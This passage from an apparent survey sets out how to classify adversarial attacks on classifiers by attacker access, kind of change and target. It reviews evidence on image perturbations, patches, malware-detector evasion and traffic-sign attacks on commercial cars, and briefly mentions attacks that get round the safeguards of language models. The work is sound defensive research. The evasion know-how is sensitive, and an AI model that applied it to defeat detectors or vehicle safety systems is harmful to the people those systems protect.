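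| **Training** | The full training procedure; some property of it, such as the loss function |
| **Defence** | The defence and its settings; the defence without its settings; a list of possible defences |

They represent each item the attacker knows as an "information extraction oracle", an imaginary device that takes a query and returns information. The label oracle, for example, takes an image and returns the target's label for it. The parameter oracle returns the target's parameters, whichever image it is given. An oracle can also count the queries left, so it can represent an attacker limited to 1,000 label queries. If an attacker has two oracles and neither makes the other redundant, a combined oracle returns both answers.

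Oracle A dominates oracle B if a program can always turn A's answer into B's in a feasible time. Extra rules cover lists and combinations. For instance, the exact architecture dominates a list of candidate architectures that includes it.

Scores dominate labels, meaning that an attacker can work out the label from the scores but not the scores from the label. If the scores are 0.70 for "cat", 0.20 for "dog" and 0.10 for "fox", the attacker picks the largest and gets the label "cat". Fenaux and Kerschbaum prove that the reverse is impossible by imagining two models that give identical scores for every image except one, for which the scores differ but the top label is the same. An attacker who sees only labels can't tell the models apart, so no program can reliably recover the scores.

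Parameters in turn dominate scores, because anyone who has the parameters can run the model and compute the scores. An attacker generally can't determine a nonlinear model's exact parameters from a finite number of scores, but may be able to approximate them. Linear models are an exception. An attacker who knows the form of the three-input classifier can work out all three weights from three well-chosen queries.

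Some pairs of attackers can't be ranked. If one attacker receives scores and another receives labels and knows the exact architecture, neither dominates the other, because scores don't reveal the architecture with certainty, and labels and the architecture don't determine the scores. Query limits create more such pairs. For example, 100 score queries don't provide everything that 100,000 label queries do, or vice versa. The order is therefore only partial, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum draw it as a branching diagram instead of a ladder.

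Dominance determines which rows of the matrix a defender has to read. If a service returns scores, its owner should also read the rows for label-only attacks, because an attacker who sees scores can use any of these that fit within the same number of queries. Attacks that need neither replies nor training data also apply. Attacks that need the training data apply only if the attacker could get it, for example because the owner used a public dataset.

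### Five records from one paper

Fenaux and Kerschbaum demonstrate their categories on the paper in which Mądry and colleagues introduced their form of PGD. It tests five attackers against a model with adversarial training:

| Attack | Model | Data | Training | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PGD on the target** | Parameters | None | Loss function | None |
| **PGD on the target with another loss** | Parameters | None | None | Full |
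| **Transfer from an independently trained copy** | Scores, architecture | Training data | Full procedure | Full |
| **Transfer from a copy trained only on unaltered images** | Scores, architecture | Training data | Full procedure | None |
| **Transfer from a different architecture** | Possible architectures | Training data | Full procedure | Full |

On the five-level axis, two of these records belong under parameters and the other three under "no replies, with the training data".

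Some entries are questionable. The first row records no knowledge of the defence, while the accompanying text gives the attacker full knowledge. The two transfers from a copy are marked "scores", although their descriptions don't mention any queries to the target. The fourth row records full knowledge of the training procedure but none of the defence, which in this case is part of the training procedure. A second coder would probably have noticed all three problems, and definitions with examples would have helped to prevent them.

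### How much each level of access helps

For their comparison, Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected 83 papers, mostly from 2022 or later, and narrowed them to 20. They found the following average success rates for untargeted attacks on undefended ImageNet models. L0 is the number of pixels changed.

| Access | Attack | Success rate | Models | Norm, with budget where given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Labels** | MASSA | 99.49% | 2 | L2 |
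| **Scores** | Pixle | 98.5% | 2 | L0 |
| **Parameters** | LGV, white-box version | 97.1% | 1 | L∞ |
| **No replies, with training data** | BIA | 93.48% | 5 | L∞, 10/256 |
| **No replies, with training data** | ATA | 79.65% | 3 | L0, 1,024 pixels |
| **No replies, with training data** | LGV, transfer version | 72.4% | 3 | L∞ |

An attacker with the parameters can compute the labels and run MASSA too, so labels can't be more useful than parameters. The results make them look more useful because the norms, budgets and target models differ. Budgets also change over time. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes a move in transfer research from 16/255 to 8/255 and even 4/255, because the larger budget had become too easy. Wang and colleagues still used 16/255 in 2026.

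The table does support the more modest conclusion that undefended models are easy to fool at each of these levels. Fenaux and Kerschbaum go further and suggest that transfer may be easier than researchers had thought, provided the attacker has the training data and knows the training procedure.

Success rates can also mislead because a classifier makes mistakes without any attack. Fenaux and Kerschbaum propose a relative score, the square of the error rate under attack minus the square of the error rate on unaltered images. BIA's transfer attack raised the error rate of a ResNet-50 from 24.39% to 95.56%, so its score is

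0.9556² − 0.2439² ≈ 0.913 − 0.059 = 0.854

The score is negative if the attack does worse than no attack. Squaring the error rates makes the same increase count for more against a worse classifier. Raising the error rate from 15% to 21% scores 0.022, while raising it from 75% to 81% scores 0.094, over four times as much. Recording both error rates avoids this problem and lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

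The evidence on defended models is weaker. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, Fenaux and Kerschbaum report an average of 47.52% for the transfer attack AEG, compared with about 42% for two attacks that use the model's parameters. The five AEG results actually average 42.52%. They also come from different models. On the one defended by Mądry and colleagues' method, AEG reached only 21.6%, and that model already misclassified 12.9% of unaltered images.

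Djilani and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, with the same target, norm and budget for every attack. They used 5,000 ImageNet images, a budget of 4/255 in the L∞ norm and a ResNet-50 with adversarial training:

| Access | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Parameters** | AutoAttack | 43.84% |
| **Scores** | Square | 16.05% |
| **Labels** | SignFlip | 4.29% |
| **No replies, with training data** | LGV | 2.92% |

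Here attacks that use parameters do better than those that use scores, which do better than those that use labels, as dominance implies. The gap between label-based and transfer attacks is small, and which does better depends on the target. On an undefended ResNet-50 with the same budget, the transfer attack LGV reached a 90.11% success rate, while the label-based attack SignFlip did not exceed 40%. Neither labels nor transfer dominates the other, so a defender has to check both.

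Knowing whether the target has a defence also helps an attacker choose the better surrogate. Against a heavily defended Swin-L, a transfer attack called GHOST succeeded 0.53% of the time with an ordinary surrogate and 8.16% with an adversarially trained one. Against an undefended ResNet-50, the adversarially trained surrogate reduced GHOST's success rate from 49.36% to 17.95%.

Even these figures need care when a coder compares them with others, because papers count success differently. Fenaux and Kerschbaum list a 64.7% success rate for ACG, another attack that uses the parameters, on a ResNet-50 with what appears to be the same defence. This is far above AutoAttack's 43.84%, but it includes the 35.98% of images that the model gets wrong without any attack, whereas Djilani and colleagues count only answers that the attack changes. Excluding the existing errors gives (64.7 − 35.98) / (100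 − 35.98), or about 45%, which removes most of the difference.

### A coding form

The form below has one field for the axis and seven for details that a reader can filter by. Every field allows "not stated". The coder enters what the attack needs, even if the researchers had more. For example, researchers who test a label-only attack on their own model have its parameters, but the coder still files the record under labels. How often real attackers have the access an attack needs is a separate question.

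| Field | Allowed values | Transfer from an independently trained copy (Mądry and colleagues) | PDF attack through a surrogate (Biggio and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access (axis)** | Parameters; scores; labels; no replies, with training data; no replies, without training data | No replies, with training data | Labels |
| **Queries** | Total, and number per input | Not applicable | 100 in total |
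| **Model design** | Exact; type or candidates only; unknown | Exact | Type only |
| **Data** | Training data; same distribution; other; none | Training data | Same distribution |
| **Features** | Known; partly known | Known | Known |
| **Training procedure** | Full; named parts; unknown | Full | Learning algorithm |
| **Defence** | No defence; known with settings; known without settings; candidates; unknown | Known with settings | No defence |
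| **Surrogate** | None; number and how obtained | One, trained on the target's data | One, trained on files labelled by the target |

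## Recording how the input may be changed

The matrix's second axis records the kind of change an attacker makes to the input, because access to a model doesn't determine which changes are possible. Someone who has a malware detector's parameters can calculate which features of a file to change, but they still need a file that has the new features and runs. Most papers describe the change by a norm and a budget, which suits small changes to images but works poorly for files, network traffic and physical objects.

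### Norms and budgets

A norm reduces a perturbation to a single number, and different norms can rank the same perturbations differently. For an input with four values, two such perturbations are a = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) and b = (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2).

| Norm | What it measures | Size of a | Size of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L0** | Number of values changed | 2 | 4 |
| **L2** | Square root of the sum of the squared changes | 0.5 | 0.4 |
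| **L∞** | Largest change to any value | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Of a and b, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.3 may use only b, and one who may change only two values may use only a.

Budgets in different norms aren't interchangeable either. If an attacker changes each of n values by ε, the L2 size of the perturbation is ε√n. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 permits an L2 change of up to

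(8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 0.0314 × 55.4 ≈ 1.74

An L2 budget of 1.74 permits much more than an L∞ budget of 8/255. For example, the attacker can turn one black pixel white, because changing its three colour values from 0 to 1 is a change of L2 size √3, or about 1.73. The L∞ size of that change is 1, about 32 times the L∞ budget. A defence that stops every L2 change up to 1.74 therefore also stops every L∞ change up to 8/255, but the reverse is false. The conversion also depends on the size of the image. At 224 by 224 pixels, the same L∞ budget permits an L2 change of up to 12.2.

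A coder should therefore copy the norm, the budget and the scale of the values from the paper without converting them. For L0, it also helps to note whether the researchers counted pixels or colour values, since one colour pixel has three values. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) says that attacks on a defence should use the norm stated in the defence's claim. If a defence is claimed to resist L2 changes of up to 1.5, examples with an L∞ size below 0.1 don't refute the claim, though they may show that the defence is of limited use. On a 28-by-28 image, such examples can have an L2 size of up to 2.8, which is above the claimed limit.

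Some norms are meaningless for certain inputs. For example, many Android malware detectors use features that are either 0 or 1, such as whether an app requests a certain permission. Any change to such a feature has size 1, so an L∞ budget allows no changes if it is below 1 and every change otherwise. Carlini and colleagues suggest L0 for these features.

### Six kinds of change

The kind-of-change axis can have six values, each with its own sort of bound.

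| Kind of change | What the attacker does | Bound to record |
|---|---|---|
| **Norm-bounded** | Changes any values within a budget | Norm, budget and scale |
| **Patch** | Replaces one region of a digital image with any pattern | Area and position |
| **Transformation** | Rotates, shifts or recolours the input | Angle, distance or range of colours |
| **No original** | Creates the input from scratch | Not applicable |
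| **Physical object** | Changes something before a camera or microphone records it | Size, materials and the conditions tested |
| **Discrete** | Adds, removes or replaces words, code or packets | Number and type of edits |

A printed patch is both a patch and a physical object, so the coder needs a rule for choosing only one value. The simplest rule is to ask first where the attacker makes the change. If the change is made in front of the sensor, the record belongs under "physical object", and a separate field can describe the pattern. A paper yields two records if it reports tests of a patch pasted into stored images and then of a printed copy.

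Brown and colleagues introduced adversarial patches in 2017, according to *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026). The attacker may use any colours, so norms describe patches poorly. A 5-by-5 patch on a 32-by-32 image changes only 75 of the 3,072 values, but the L2 norm of the change can reach √75, or about 8.7, five times the 1.74 calculated above.

Recent work concentrates on patches that people can wear. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports tests on seven detectors. Its patches worked particularly well against the architecture used to design them. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers printed a patch on A4 paper and fixed it to a pedestrian's chest. The detector missed the pedestrian, although it had found them with a confidence above 0.9 when they held a blank sheet. This comparison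 rules out the possibility that the paper merely hid the person. But the researchers tested only at close range and could not fully control the surroundings. Evidence on defences is less advanced. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares 11 defences but leaves patches printed on clothes or cars to future work.

Transformations can be large in every norm and still hard to see. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the example of shifting an image by one pixel, which changes every value in a row by the maximum amount if the row alternates between 0 and 1. Limiting the transformation itself works better. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, note that the rotations of an image don't fit inside a norm bound, but that researchers can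 bound the angle instead.

Colour changes and edits made with image generators often have no bound, and the results are called "unrestricted" adversarial examples. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) attributes the interest in them to better defences, which increasingly defeat small perturbations. Researchers who develop unrestricted attacks often describe the changes as imperceptible. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim for six attacks, three that changed colours and three that used diffusion models, a type of image generator. Each of 346 people rated 50 real and 50 altered images on a five-point scale. An attack would pass if the average ratings of real and altered images differed by no more than 0.2 points, and none of the six passed.

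The six attacks also failed often against the model, a ResNet-50 with adversarial training. In total, 17,796 attempts produced 6,924 adversarial examples, a success rate of 39%. The attacks remain relevant to attackers who don't need to hide the change to the input.

Inputs that have no original need a different measure of success. Fazlija and colleagues exclude them from their definition, which requires an original image that the model classified correctly. For these inputs, the coder has to note who decided the correct label.

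A discrete input, such as a word, can't be adjusted slightly the way a pixel can. A spammer can replace a word or leave it alone, and a single edit can change the meaning completely. For example, adding "not" to a film review changes only one word, but if the classifier's answer then changes, the new answer is probably correct.

### One input or many

Serban and colleagues observe that most attacks compute a new perturbation for each input. A universal perturbation is a single change d that makes f(x + d) wrong for most inputs x. The attacker can prepare it in advance and reuse it, which suits attacks on live video or on a sign that many cars will pass. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2025 attack that uses stickers as a universal perturbation for traffic signs.

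Whether a perturbation is universal or input-specific needs its own field because any type of change to an existing input can be either. The  distinction also affects what the success rate means. For an input-specific attack, 80% means that the attacker found a working perturbation for 80% of the inputs. For a universal attack, it means that one perturbation worked on 80% of them, and the figure is informative only if the researchers tested the perturbation on inputs they had not used to design it.

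### What attackers must preserve

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five "action spaces" by what the attacker may submit, rather than by the size of the change. A limit on size gives no reason why an attacker would keep to it.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Indistinguishable perturbation** | A given input with changes that a person can't detect | A photograph with invisible changes, as in the experiments by Szegedy and colleagues |
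| **Content-preserving perturbation** | A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| **Non-suspicious input** | Anything that seems real to a person | A television advertisement that triggers a voice assistant |
| **Content-constrained input** | Anything with the required content or function | Spam that still advertises a product, or malware that still works |
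| **Unconstrained input** | Anything | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The second and fourth differ in whether the attacker can choose the starting input. The pirate has to stream a particular match, while a spammer can write a new advertisement. It also matters who sees the input. The pirate's viewers want the attack to succeed and will put up with a cropped picture, whereas a guard at a checkpoint is looking for disguises.

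The example in the first row comes from a laboratory because Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real-world one. Yet they found that well over fifty papers on defences used roughly this setting. The attacker receives a random input and may change it only within a small norm budget. The attackers in the papers' examples would have little reason to stay within these limits. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A malware author needs the program to run, but has no reason to keep the number of changed features small.

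An attacker may not need to perturb the input. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs and hopes for a mistake. If a classifier has a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one error in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Defences against small perturbations often increase the ordinary error rate, which makes this attack more likely to succeed.

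They also tried larger changes against Mądry and colleagues' defence for handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks within its L∞ budget of 0.3. When they altered only the background and left the digit readable, the defence failed every time. Drawing a line at random across the image also defeated it, after a median of six queries and without access to the model's parameters.

### Norm-bounded tests as a minimum

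Carlini and colleagues concede that norm bounds are a poor match for real threats, but defend them as a precise and measurable test. They argue that a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, though a model that passes may still fail against them. Goodfellow co-authored both this defence and the critique by Gilmer and colleagues. The two positions are compatible, since a test can be a useful minimum without representing any likely attacker.

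Mangal and colleagues also call resistance to norm-bounded attacks a minimal requirement. They add that nobody can formally specify when two images mean the same thing. A second model could judge the similarity, but an attacker might fool both models at once.

Models still fall short of this minimum. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe robustness to norm-bounded perturbations as largely unsolved. Defences such as adversarial training make small perturbations fail more often, but some still succeed. Rando and colleagues also point out that attacks on the safeguards of large language models have no comparable bound. The model should never produce harmful text, whatever the input, so the attacker has no original input to stay close to.

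The argument for a minimum depends on the attacker being able to make the small change. That assumption is reasonable for someone who uploads an image and controls every pixel, but much weaker for malware, where a small change to the features may not correspond to any file.

### Problem-space constraints

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that a model receives, from the problem space, which contains the actual files, images or packets. They require a problem-space attack to specify four things:

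1. Available transformations: which changes the attacker can make to the object, such as adding code but not removing it.
2. Preserved semantics: what the object must still do, and which tests verify it.
3. Plausibility: what would make the object look genuine to a person who inspects it.
4. Robustness to preprocessing: which automatic steps, such as image compression or the removal of unused code, the change must survive.

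An attack can meet some of these constraints and fail others. Grosse and colleagues added entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that declares the app's permissions and components. The additions don't affect how the app works, but a filter that deletes unused permissions would undo the attack.

Let z be the original object and φ the program that extracts its features, so that φ(z) = x. The attacker calculates a useful perturbation δ and then looks for a series of changes T that produces it. The result is usually

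φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where η stands for side-effect features, the extra changes needed to keep the object valid. If an attacker adds a web address to an Android app by copying code from another app, for instance, the code may bring other classes and function calls with it. These can make the app look more or less suspicious, and the attacker generally can't calculate their effect in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits that the domain imposes. A feature-space attack guarantees a problem-space one only if the attacker can produce every combination of feature values within those limits, as they can with pixels. A feature-space success against a malware detector is therefore a reason to look for a working file, but a coder shouldn't record it as if one had been found.

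### Feature vectors without a real object

Network traffic is a simple example of the gap. *SoK: Realistic Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Intelligent Network Intrusion Detection* (2023) considers a Slowloris attack, which overloads a web server by holding many connections open. Two of the detector's features are the shortest and longest times between packets. The original traffic has gaps of 20 to 30 seconds, and the server closes any connection that is silent for more than 30 seconds. All three altered versions below might fool the detector.

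| Version | Shortest gap | Longest gap | L∞ change | Outcome on a real network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 22 s | 28 s | 2 s | The attack still works |
| **Second** | 18 s | 32 s | 2 s | The server closes the connection, so the traffic is harmless |
| **Third** | 26 s | 24 s | 6 s | Impossible, because the shortest gap exceeds the longest |

The first two versions are the same size in L0, L2 and L∞, so no budget in any of these norms could allow the working attack and exclude the harmless version. A 30-second limit on the longest gap separates them.

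The same problem affects malware. *Tarallo* (2025), an attack on detectors that monitor a program's behaviour, starts from the observation that some feature vectors match no valid program. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that some files may have no evading version, and a success rate should count those files as failures. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes an Android malware benchmark that handles the mismatch between feature vectors and real programs by testing altered feature vectors and altered apps on separate tracks.

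Many researchers stay in the feature space because it is much faster. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) found that PGD took an average of 0.002 seconds to alter a malware feature vector, while an attack called AIMED took 45.3 seconds to alter an actual file. They then trained models on feature-space examples and tested them against realistic attacks. This training protected a detector of botnet traffic, helped a text classifier only a little, and did not protect the malware detector. The feature-space malware examples changed the features in different directions from the realistic ones, and by much less.

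In *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026), the attacker may change each feature by up to a fixed amount, and the attack succeeds if the classifier labels the altered vector as benign. A coder can record this limit exactly, but should enter "no file produced" under the check for preserved behaviour.

### Weak tests of working malware

Even attacks on real files need checking. Pierazzi and colleagues copied code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones and reported thousands of realistic evasive apps. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this attack and nine others and found that most researchers had checked only whether the altered app could be installed and started. Malware often runs in the background, so an app can pass this test after losing its malicious behaviour.

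Scano and colleagues rate the ten attacks by the share of apps that still work after being altered. They rate three low, including the one by Pierazzi and colleagues, two medium and five high. The five rated high change few components, so they are less effective against varied detectors. Scano and colleagues were also presenting a rival attack of their own, which they rate high for both working apps and effectiveness against varied detectors. But their test is stricter, because it compares the execution logs and Android API calls of the original and altered apps as they run. With this check, their attack still roughly halved the number of detections by commercial scanners on VirusTotal.

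Researchers haven't settled whether copying code from harmless apps is a realisable attack. *More Is Never Less* (2026), published five months later, still treats it as one that produces an evasive version of every malware sample. A matrix should therefore record how the researchers checked the altered app as well as whether they reported success.

In DroidBreaker, Scano and colleagues encode the possible changes to an app so that gradient descent can choose among them. An attacker who has the model's parameters can therefore use them directly to select changes. This weakens an earlier assumption about access. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes attacks on actual files as almost always black-box, because gradients can't pass through the program that extracts the features.

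### What to record

Each record needs a mathematical bound on the change, so that readers can compare results and repeat the test. It also needs a statement of what the change must preserve, so that a threat modeller can judge whether a real attacker would face the same limits. The form below adds the fields needed to check both.

| Field | Allowed values | PGD on handwritten digits (Mądry and colleagues) | Added manifest entries (Grosse and colleagues) |
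|---|---|---|---|
| **Kind of change (axis)** | Norm-bounded; patch; transformation; no original; physical object; discrete | Norm-bounded | Discrete |
| **Mathematical bound** | Norm, budget and scale; or area, angle, number of edits; none | L∞, 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 | L0, with additions only |
| **Must be preserved** | Appearance; content; plausibility; function; nothing. Several may apply | Content: the digit a person would read | Function: the malicious behaviour |
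| **How checked** | Not checked; follows from the method; named test; human judgement; no file produced | Assumed from the budget | Follows from the method |
| **Original input** | Given; chosen by the attacker; none | Given | Given |
| **Scope** | One input; universal | One input | One input |
| **Preprocessing** | Steps survived; steps that defeat the attack | Not stated | Removing unused permissions defeats it |

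## Recording what is attacked and which error is wanted

The third axis of the 150-cell grid is the target, which has two meanings in this field. A "target model" is the model under attack, while a "targeted" attack seeks one particular wrong output. Wang, Ge and colleagues use both senses in the glossary of their transfer benchmark, and the overlap affects how readers interpret their numbers. They define the attack success rate as the share of adversarial examples that the target model misclassifies, which is the untargeted measure. Their tables of targeted attacks must use a stricter count, because most of the rates for an adversarially trained model are close to zero, while that model gets about 40% of the images wrong even under weak untargeted attacks. OPS is an exception at 45.2%, and a reader can't tell from the table whether it is really that much better or whether its row counts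 any wrong label.

A matrix needs separate columns for the component attacked and the wrong output sought. The component can serve as the axis, and the wrong output can be a field that readers filter by.

### Kinds of wrong output

When a model has only two labels, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, because each input has only one wrong label. For these models, the coder should record whether the attacker wants a false negative or a false positive. A malware detector makes a false negative when it passes a harmful file and a false positive when it blocks a harmless one. Most attackers want the false negative. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* that ransomware earns its developers nothing unless it gets past the detector.

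The terms "false positive" and "false negative" depend on what the system is looking for. A thief who holds a stolen phone up to their own face wants a false positive, a match with the owner, while a fugitive walking past a police camera wants a false negative. It is safer to describe the error itself, as in "harmful file accepted" or "stranger matched".

Some models return a whole scene instead of one label. A segmentation model, for example, labels every pixel of an image as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Assion, Schlicht and colleagues (2019), in *The Attack Generator*, whose main aim is to recombine parts of known attacks into new ones, list three goals for an attacker who wants a particular false scene:

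- static target: the model returns the same false scene whatever the camera records, such as an empty street
- dynamic target: one class, such as pedestrians, disappears and the rest of the scene stays correct
- confusing target: objects keep their labels but change position or size, so that a pedestrian seems further away

A permanently empty street would look odd in heavy traffic, whereas a scene that lacks only its pedestrians remains plausible. Removing a class therefore requires measuring both how much of the class disappeared and how much of the rest stayed the same.

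*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes an attack that shifts an object's estimated position. A fixed camouflage pattern on the object looks different from different angles, so the estimate changes as a car approaches. In one case the position errors were 0.31, 0.63 and 0.91 metres. The object seemed to be moving into the car's path, and the car braked hard.

### Why targeted attacks are usually harder

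An adversarial example that produces the attacker's chosen wrong label also counts as an untargeted success, but an untargeted success rarely produces a label chosen in advance. With 1,000 possible labels, an untargeted attacker can succeed with any of the 999 wrong ones, while a targeted attacker needs one in particular.

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on 500 images that every model in the comparison had classified correctly. The figures below are for OPS, the best of the seven transfer attacks they ran from an undefended ResNet-50 surrogate.

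| L∞ budget | Goal | Success on the surrogate | Average success on three other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **16/255** | Untargeted | 99.8% | 71.9% |
| **16/255** | Targeted | 100% | 11.7% |
| **4/255** | Untargeted | 96.4% | 14.3% |
| **4/255** | Targeted | 95.0% | 0.3% |

The attack produced the chosen label on the surrogate almost every time, so the difficulty is in transferring it to other models. Two models may both misclassify an altered image but give it different wrong labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues add that a perturbation budget of 16/255 can damage an image enough to cause errors in many models, which raises the untargeted success rate but seldom produces the chosen label.

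The gap between untargeted and targeted success rates varies too much for a coder to estimate the targeted rate from the untargeted one. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the average success rate of the BSR attack fell from 74.0% untargeted to 23.6% targeted, while that of L2T fell only from 76.4% to 56.6%. The targeted versions also ran for 300 steps instead of 10. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), the untargeted attack was easier on one collection of road signs, but on another the targeted and untargeted attacks had similar success rates and needed similar numbers of queries.

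The coder should also record what counted as success. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* counts a targeted transfer as successful if the chosen label is among the model's five most likely answers, because few attempts by any method put it first. Many of these attacks would therefore fail to produce the chosen label in a system that acts only on the top answer.

### Components

The target axis can have five values, based on the data that the component receives. A separate field gives the exact component.

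| Target (axis) | Component | Output | Errors an attacker may want |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Images or video** | Classifier | One label | Any wrong label; a chosen label |
| | Object detector | Boxes around objects, with labels and scores | Object missed, invented, relabelled or moved |
| | Segmentation model | A label for every pixel | False scene; class removed; objects moved or resized |
| **Sound** | Speech recogniser | Text | Wrong words; a chosen command |
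| **Text** | Classifier or text generator | A label or text | Spam accepted; forbidden text produced |
| **Files or network traffic** | Malware or intrusion detector | Harmful or harmless | Attack accepted; harmless activity blocked |
| **Images with text** | Vision-language model | Text | Wrong answer; a chosen answer |

The component affects which attacks make sense. A classifier must choose some label for a picture of a stop sign, but an object detector can fail to report the sign at all. A text generator may have no single correct output, and Wang, Ge and colleagues describe how research has shifted from causing wrong labels to getting round restrictions. For attacks of this second kind, the record needs to include who or what judged the output to be forbidden.

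Malware detectors differ in how they handle long files. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a harmless 100 MB program with harmful code inserted near its end. A detector that cuts files to a fixed length receives the same data with or without the inserted code, so it can't distinguish the two versions. Many security products also combine several types of evidence, such as a web page's address and the properties of its server. An attack that alters only the address may fail against such a product even if it defeats a detector that uses only the address.

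With vision-language models, the attacker may change one kind of input and cause an error in another kind of output. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* applies untargeted PGD to the images given to two such models, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, and measures how much their accuracy at answering questions falls. Llama was less accurate to begin with but lost less accuracy under attack. Wang, Zheng and colleagues changed only one part of the vision-language models they tested, the visual encoder, which converts the image into numbers, and kept the same language model. Their results for these models belong under "visual encoder" because they don't show whether an attack would transfer between two complete chatbots.

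### One component in a larger system

A deployed model is usually one step in a pipeline, and the steps around it can stop an attack or give the attacker another way in.

Preprocessing happens before classification, and some perturbations survive it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report an average transfer success rate of 80.4% against filters, compression and image-cleaning models, using a perturbation budget of 4/255. Their surrogate had the same classifier as the target and differed only in its preprocessing, so an attacker without that classifier might do worse.

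Some systems route each input to a specialised model. Gmail, for example, uses a model to identify an attachment's file type, and a misidentified file can go to the wrong scanner. An attacker who fools the file-type model may therefore not need to fool the malware detector.

Later steps can correct an error. If a bank's staff review uncertain payments, an attack that only makes the fraud detector less confident sends the payment to a person. In a car, a tracker links detections from successive frames, so the car can keep track of an object that the detector briefly misses. Attacks can also make the tracker fail. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) evaluates them by whether they break an object's path into fragments or create paths for objects that don't exist. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that even a false path may not make the car brake or crash unless it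 is close enough to affect the car.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested published attacks that hide stop signs from object detectors. They filmed printed signs from 45 metres down to 4 and measured how often each detector found them at each distance. They then removed detections to match those rates in a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and vehicle controls. The attacks succeeded up to 71.2% of the time on the detectors alone, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph because the tracker had always started tracking the sign before the car needed to brake.

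The 71.2% is misleading because it is an average over nine distance ranges, and in five of them the detector, YOLO v2, never found the unaltered sign either. The same average for the unaltered sign is 66.4%, so the attack added only about five percentage points.

The simulated car was still vulnerable when Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for braking distance and the rest of the pipeline, which raised the rate of stop-sign violations by about 70 percentage points. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani (2026) also found that an attack has to last. One simulated pedestrian wearing an adversarial patch never stopped the car in 10 runs, and neither did two standing still, but two moving together stopped it in up to half of the runs.

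### Traffic-sign attacks on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports an early successful attack on a commercial car, but a result for one system doesn't show how common the weakness is. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, labelled C1 to C4 to conceal the makers. C1 recognised stop signs, C3 and C4 recognised 25 mph speed-limit signs, and C2 recognised both, which gave five combinations of car and sign.

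They reproduced three attacks that hide signs. One, RP₂, comes from the same group as the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues. They prepared each attack on two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and had no access to the cars' software. They set up the printed signs on the roof of a car park and drove each car past at 5 mph, three times per combination. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it.

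| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Successes with YOLO v5 as surrogate | Successes with Faster R-CNN as surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RP₂** | 18.9% | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| **SIB** | 46.1% | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| **FTE** | 89.8% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Only 2 of the 30 tests (6.67%) succeeded, compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original papers, which mostly used academic models. Both successes were against C2's recognition of stop signs, and both worked in all three runs. Neither attack hid the speed-limit sign from the same car.

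Wang, Xie and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing the locations of signs. To check, they showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 still responded as if the sign were there, even though an ordinary tracker usually keeps an object for less than three seconds.

This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to make a false one appear. Suppose the car has m chances to detect and store a sign as it approaches, and the attack succeeds on chance i with probability pᵢ. Then

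hiding a sign: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

making a sign appear: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ)

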